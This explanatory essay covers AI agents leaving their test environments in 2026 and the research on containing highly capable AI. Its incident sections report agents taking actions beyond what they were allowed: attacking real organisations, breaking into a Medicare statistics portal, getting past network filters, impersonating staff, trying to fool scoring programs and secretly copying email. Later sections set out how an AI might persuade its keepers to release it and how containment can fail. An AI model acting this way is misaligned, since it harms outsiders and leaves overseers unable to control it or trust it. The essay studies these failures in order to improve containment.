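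Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is reasonable for the initial break-ins, because the models had been told to attack and misinformed about where they were. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognising that the systems were real. Anthropic itself says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, whatever it believed. For example, after failing to get a phone number for an email account, the model tried to obtain money to buy one.

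### A low rate with serious harm

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004%, or one in 23,500. Several things make this figure less reassuring than it looks.

Most of the runs may have had no open connection, or may have reached the intended target without trouble. Anthropic doesn't report how often a model attacked a real organisation when it had an open connection and was having difficulty with its task. That rate must be higher than the rate across all runs, possibly much higher.

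Laboratories also run many tests, and at the same rate a million runs would produce about 43 such cases. The number of runs doesn't determine the number of victims. One run of Mythos 5 put malicious code on 15 systems, while four runs of Opus 4.7 all hit the same company. A small h in the earlier formula is therefore little reassurance when L_out has no limit and falls on people who never agreed to the test.

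Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and four days later it notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations. It plans to monitor transcripts continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously. It also lists simple measures that might have prevented the incidents, such as testing every route to the internet before a run and stating clearly which systems the model may attack. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

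### Further cases up to December

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents live internet access in 122 runs. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that one agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that an agent faked identities to plant malware. An agent with live internet access can harm strangers in these ways without getting past any technical barrier.

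OpenAI's reviews kept finding older cases. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, criticised the company for disclosing one of them late. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a public process for such disclosures, with six initial reports. A month later, Forlini counted 19 reports. Most of the incidents dated from May or June, and OpenAI had learned of them months later. In one, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned the money.

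On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The company had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It sent the warning to a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. This is the best-documented delay in reporting such an incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from government documents released on 23 November.

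On 20 September, after most of the repairs had begun, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September it had said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The harm from the 20 September incident seems to have been slight, but the new network controls still had a gap.

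Meta also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay is not evidence that one of Meta's agents had left a test environment.

In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly reached a real website during a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that 80 agents had to answer ten nonexistent questions from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. They could search the website of Epoch AI, which publishes the benchmark. The agents looked for administrator passwords, tried to break in and impersonated Epoch's employees. Epoch noticed and agreed to let the test continue on a local copy of its site. The agents recognised the copy and twice got back to the real site. After Trajectory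 Labs blocked direct connections, one agent still retrieved public pages through another company's service.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes the most recent disclosure, OpenAI's announcement on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and the incident did not involve an outside system.

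### Common causes

| Case | Way out | Who noticed first | Time until the tester knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Flaws in a shared package service | Hugging Face | 9 days from the first break-in |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Internet left open by mistake | Anthropic, in old records | About 3 months for the earliest run |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Internet access during a research task | OpenAI, in old records | Up to 54 days |
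| Gemini 4 Argon | Permitted access to one website | Epoch AI | During the test |

The agents got out in different ways, but they usually left the intended path after something had blocked it. OpenAI's agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude couldn't reach its fictional target. The Medicare agent had first failed to get data from another Australian agency. Trajectory Labs had deliberately made its task impossible. Laboratories should therefore check that every task is solvable and reward agents for reporting that they are stuck. This costs far less than a new sandbox, although a large set of tasks will always contain some broken ones.

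Agents also found one another in two of the cases. Gemini's agents set up a message board, much as OpenAI's had. Through a shared board, one agent's discovery can reach all the others within hours.

### Configuration errors or a new kind of problem?

One view is that these incidents were ordinary mistakes. A shared login, an unpatched kernel and an unchecked connection would each have worried a security engineer twenty years ago. Least privilege would have prevented much of the damage. Anthropic's models mostly used basic techniques, and OpenAI wrote in its report that the core principles of security remain as vital as ever.

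Others think the models' abilities have changed the problem. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that the company had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times.

The two views explain different parts of what happened. Anthropic's incidents would not have happened if someone had tested the connection. A configuration error also explains why OpenAI's agents could reach the package service. But it doesn't explain why they found another unknown flaw and got back on the internet within two days of the repair, when an ordinary faulty program would have stopped.

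Old mistakes in a sandbox also become more dangerous as the programs inside it become more capable. A program that only converts records can run for years beside an open connection without using it, but an agent that is stuck will probably try the connection and can then use what it finds. The chance of an escape, e in the earlier formula, therefore depends on the program as well as the sandbox. A laboratory can't assume that an environment that contained last year's model will contain the next one. The Trail of Bits test suggests the same for virtual machines.

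### Air gaps and realistic tests

Punto Informatico concludes that the only solution is to always use completely isolated environments. All the harm to outsiders in these cases travelled over a network, so an air gap would have prevented it. Both the test machines and the computers that run the model would have to be disconnected from outside networks.

The main objection to isolation is that it makes some tests less informative. An agent that researches medical spending has to read websites, and a test with a few stored pages may not show how it behaves when a real site refuses access. Anthropic calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risk. Isolation can also fail while everyone believes it is working, as happened with Irregular.

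This objection is weak for the tests that did the most damage. Anthropic's exercises were supposed to have no internet access, so blocking it would not have hindered them. ExploitGym needed software packages, which OpenAI could have copied in beforehand. When a laboratory switches off a model's safeguards to measure its hacking skill, it should seal off the whole test environment and check the seal before each run by trying to connect to the outside from within.

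For tests that need the web, the next choice is a simulated internet or a stored copy of a site. The copy must be the only site the agents can reach, because Trajectory Labs' agents used their network connection to get from the copy to the original. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. If a question can be answered only on the live internet, the laboratory should leave the model's safeguards on, limit the run to sites whose owners have agreed, and have someone watching who can stop it immediately.

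## Can a program more capable than its keepers be contained?

An air gap would have prevented the harm to outsiders in the 2026 incidents, but it doesn't protect the people who read a program's results. Writers on AI worried about those readers long before any agent left a test environment. They argued that a program is useful only if it sends something out, and that its output can influence whoever reads it. A program far better than its keepers at choosing words might persuade them to open the sandbox, so it wouldn't need to find a flaw in the software.

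*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called a leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a protocol for confining a program more capable than its keepers more securely. He claimed only that the protocol "might delay" the harm while people benefited from the program's work.

### An AI that only answers questions

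Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. They called it an Oracle AI (no relation to SplitBench's grader) and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, names three weaknesses on the human side. Suppose a hospital asks such an AI to design a drug:

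- **Traps.** The drug cures the disease but has a harmful effect that the hospital's tests don't detect.
- **Social engineering.** The AI convinces a researcher that patients will die unless it gets internet access.
- **Dependence.** After a thousand good answers, the staff stop checking.

The paper still calls a question-answering AI "strictly safer" than a general one. An AI that can also act could do everything on this list and more.

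*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets two requirements for containing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The program must not tamper with its surroundings without permission, and what the testers observe must stay accurate. Even a sandbox that the program cannot escape fails the second requirement if the program can alter its own test record. This is a practical concern, because OpenAI's agents spent days in July 2026 looking for ways to deceive their scoring program.

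The paper also argues that earlier proposals were too burdensome for competing AI projects to adopt, and that lighter measures could still reduce the risk. In their later *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), the same three researchers say sandbox software should guard against leaks and attacks on the software from inside, as ordinary sandboxes are designed to do, and also against social engineering.

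One defence against social engineering is to limit how much the program can write. A 300-word reply is roughly 14,000 bits, while a yes-or-no answer is one bit and leaves no room for an argument. But a false "yes" can still do great harm if the question was whether a drug is safe and nobody checks. Developers can also try to remove the AI's motive to manipulate people, for example by training it to answer as if nobody would read the answer. That works only if training produces the intended aim, and OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating by mistake.

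### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested whether a person could resist such persuasion. He played an AI in a sealed box in two games, each with a gatekeeper who was sure that no argument could make them release it. They talked by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky offered the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for keeping him in the box until the end. Both gatekeepers let him out.

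After the second game he wrote down rules for later players:

- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or none.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper chooses to release the AI. Tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count.
- The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The AI player decides the result of any imaginary test, so if the AI offers a cure for cancer, the cure works.
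- Neither player reveals anything but the outcome unless both agree.

Yudkowsky says he later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper, which kept the AI in the box, and once as the AI.

A single release refutes a gatekeeper's claim that no words could ever work. But we can't infer much from the games about how often persuasion would succeed, because there were few of them and the players chose one another. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

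The secrecy makes them weaker still. He didn't want critics to read the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them, but without a transcript, nobody can tell whether it would work outside a game. A gatekeeper might have released the AI because that made a better story, or to make other people take the danger seriously. A real keeper would have far more to lose than $10. But a real keeper might also have to resist for years, against a program more capable than the human who played the AI.

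### An experiment on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on human readers. It compared AI models with several groups of people at changing people's opinions, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how much further the AI models moved them.

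| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, had researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

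In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It normally sent 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI was limited to about 55 words and a 92-second delay, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

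The study shows that AI models already available to customers can be more persuasive in text than skilled humans. It also supports capping the length and speed of a program's messages, though the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater. It does not show that an AI could talk a trained keeper into opening a sandbox. The participants had no duty to resist, and moving someone 13 points on a policy question is much easier than getting them to break a rule they understand.

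Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers little protection if a keeper can open the sandbox during the conversation, but it is a reason to require a delay before any change to the sandbox. The study didn't measure how much the effect fades within a few days or whether repeated conversations strengthen it, and a keeper who talks to the same program every day would need to know both.

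### The proof that harm is undecidable

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on human weakness. They argue that it is mathematically impossible to contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. Their proof relies on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program and input.

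The proof turns a question about stopping into a question about harm:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm exists. It takes any program and its input, and always answers correctly whether running them will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T only calculates and has no contact with the outside world, so it can't harm anyone.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then does something that harms people.
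4. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful step. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops.
5. Give HaltHarm to the Harm procedure without running it. "Yes" means that T stops, and "no" means that T runs forever.
6. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm can't exist.

This is close to Cohen's result about viruses and just as sound. But the step from "nobody can always predict harm" to "nobody can contain the program" is doubtful.

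### Refusing an action without predicting it

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Because the control must allow harmless actions, it has to predict which actions would cause harm. A sandbox that blocks all network traffic isn't containment in this sense, because it also blocks harmless traffic.

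Suppose the harmful step in HaltHarm is a command sent over the internet to a power station. A sandbox without network access blocks the command, so its owner doesn't need to know whether T ever stops. The owner can also set a time limit. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit, even though nobody can always tell whether a program will eventually stop.

Browsers already work this way. No procedure can predict what every page's script will do, but the browser still blocks pages from opening passwords.db. A bug can make the block fail, but the theorem that rules out such a procedure doesn't imply that the block must fail.

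*On Controllability of AI* points out that the proof, like Cohen's, covers only a procedure that has to judge every possible program. Engineers can prove that some programs are safe by restricting how they are written. For example, a program without loops or other repetition always stops. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that such methods work for tasks like train scheduling, but they argue that a superintelligence could not be useful under these restrictions, because problems such as epidemics and poverty require a program that can compute anything and takes in the state of the whole world. This argument about usefulness is weaker than the theorem, because people could keep a powerful program in a sandbox and restrict only its output.

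Containing such a program is easiest when a simple check can confirm its answers. If an untrusted program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the numbers. A mathematical proof can be very long, but a small checking program can verify each step. The keepers could have the checker read the proof, report only "valid" or "invalid", and delete the file. From a "valid" result, they would learn that the theorem is true without reading anything the program wrote. The checker becomes part of the trusted computing base, but it can be small enough to analyse completely, as Anderson required.

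Few valuable answers can be checked this way. A sandbox can block a network connection, but it can't detect a trap in a drug design. If the answer is itself a program, whoever runs it outside the sandbox again faces the problem of running untrusted code.

### A program from an alien civilisation

*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) considers a case where almost nothing is known about the program or its author. Astronomers receive a long message from space. It opens with an offer of a galactic library, in the form of an AI that will learn our language and answer questions, and includes instructions for running it.

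People could study a simple picture or text on paper. A long message would probably need a computer, and if the senders had compressed it, even unpacking it would mean running their instructions. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) adds that a message could do harm without attacking a computer, by persuading people to build a dangerous device that looks harmless.

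Hippke and Learned imagine the strictest sandbox they can, a computer on the moon with fusion bombs that its keepers can set off remotely. They expect it to fail because of the people involved. The AI might offer a cure for cancer in return for a little more computing power, or promise a guard that it can save his dying daughter. If the public learned about the AI, a movement might demand its release.

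They also argue that if the chance of escape is above zero in each period, the AI will eventually get out. That follows only if the AI runs forever and the chance doesn't shrink towards zero. At a constant 1% a year, the total chance of escape is about 63% over a century, but 1% if the keepers destroy the machine after one year.

**The case for refusing.** The earlier comparison of gains and losses can't settle whether to run the program, because nobody can estimate the gain, the chance that the program is hostile or the chance that it escapes. There are no similar programs to learn from, and the keepers can't safely test it first, because any test means running it. The worst outcome is human extinction, which exceeds any limit on acceptable losses, and nearly everyone at risk would have had no say in the decision.

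**The case for a restricted run.** Despite their title, Hippke and Learned believe that the risk is very small and the likely benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read such a message. Even if a careful team refuses to run the program, somebody else may run it on an ordinary computer if the message repeats and amateurs can receive it. The team could instead write its own software to carry out the program's instructions, with no function for reaching anything else. The senders couldn't have known the flaws in that software beforehand, although a program that learns might find some. The team could also ask the program only for proofs, let a checker read them, and destroy the machine after a fixed time.

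Hippke and Learned give no evidence for their estimate of the risk, so the case for refusing to run the program is stronger, at least at first. The message would still be there in 50 years, when people might have better ways to verify software. Waiting would mean losing whatever good the library could have done in the meantime, but running the program too early could be irreversible. If others were about to run it anyway, the restricted run would be easier to defend, though only for questions whose answers a machine can check.

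An AI laboratory is in a better position than the astronomers because it can test weaker versions first, examine how it trained the model and compare thousands of runs. But it also has competitors, which makes waiting harder.

### What the arguments assume

The arguments for and against containment assume different things about the run:

| Argument | Output | Time | Repeated use | Human discipline |
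|---|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive program will talk its way out | Free conversation | Long enough to persuade someone | Not required, but gives more chances | At least one reader who can open the sandbox will give in |
| Yudkowsky's games | Unlimited text | At least two hours | One session | One gatekeeper, who has to keep listening |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Long, fast messages | About 14 minutes | Effect of repeated talks not tested | Participants with no duty to resist |
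| Alfonseca and colleagues | Any action in the world | No limit | Every possible program and input | Irrelevant to the proof |
| Hippke and Learned on eventual escape | Conversation | No end date | The chance of escape never shrinks towards zero | Guards make mistakes or feel pity |
| A restricted run is safe enough | Short answers that a machine can check | Fixed in advance | Few runs, each from a fresh copy | Nobody loosens the limits |

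The keepers can limit the program's output, running time and number of runs before they start. It is harder to ensure that they keep to those limits, because each useful answer gives them a reason to ask for a longer one. They may also misjudge what they see, as OpenAI's staff did when they let a run continue after the alert of 27 June.

No keeper should therefore be able to lift the limits during a conversation. The machine can be built without network hardware, and a timer can cut its power. Changing the output channel can require a delay and approval from several people who haven't read the program's messages. Yudkowsky suggested a variant of his game with a committee of gatekeepers, but his rules allow only one.
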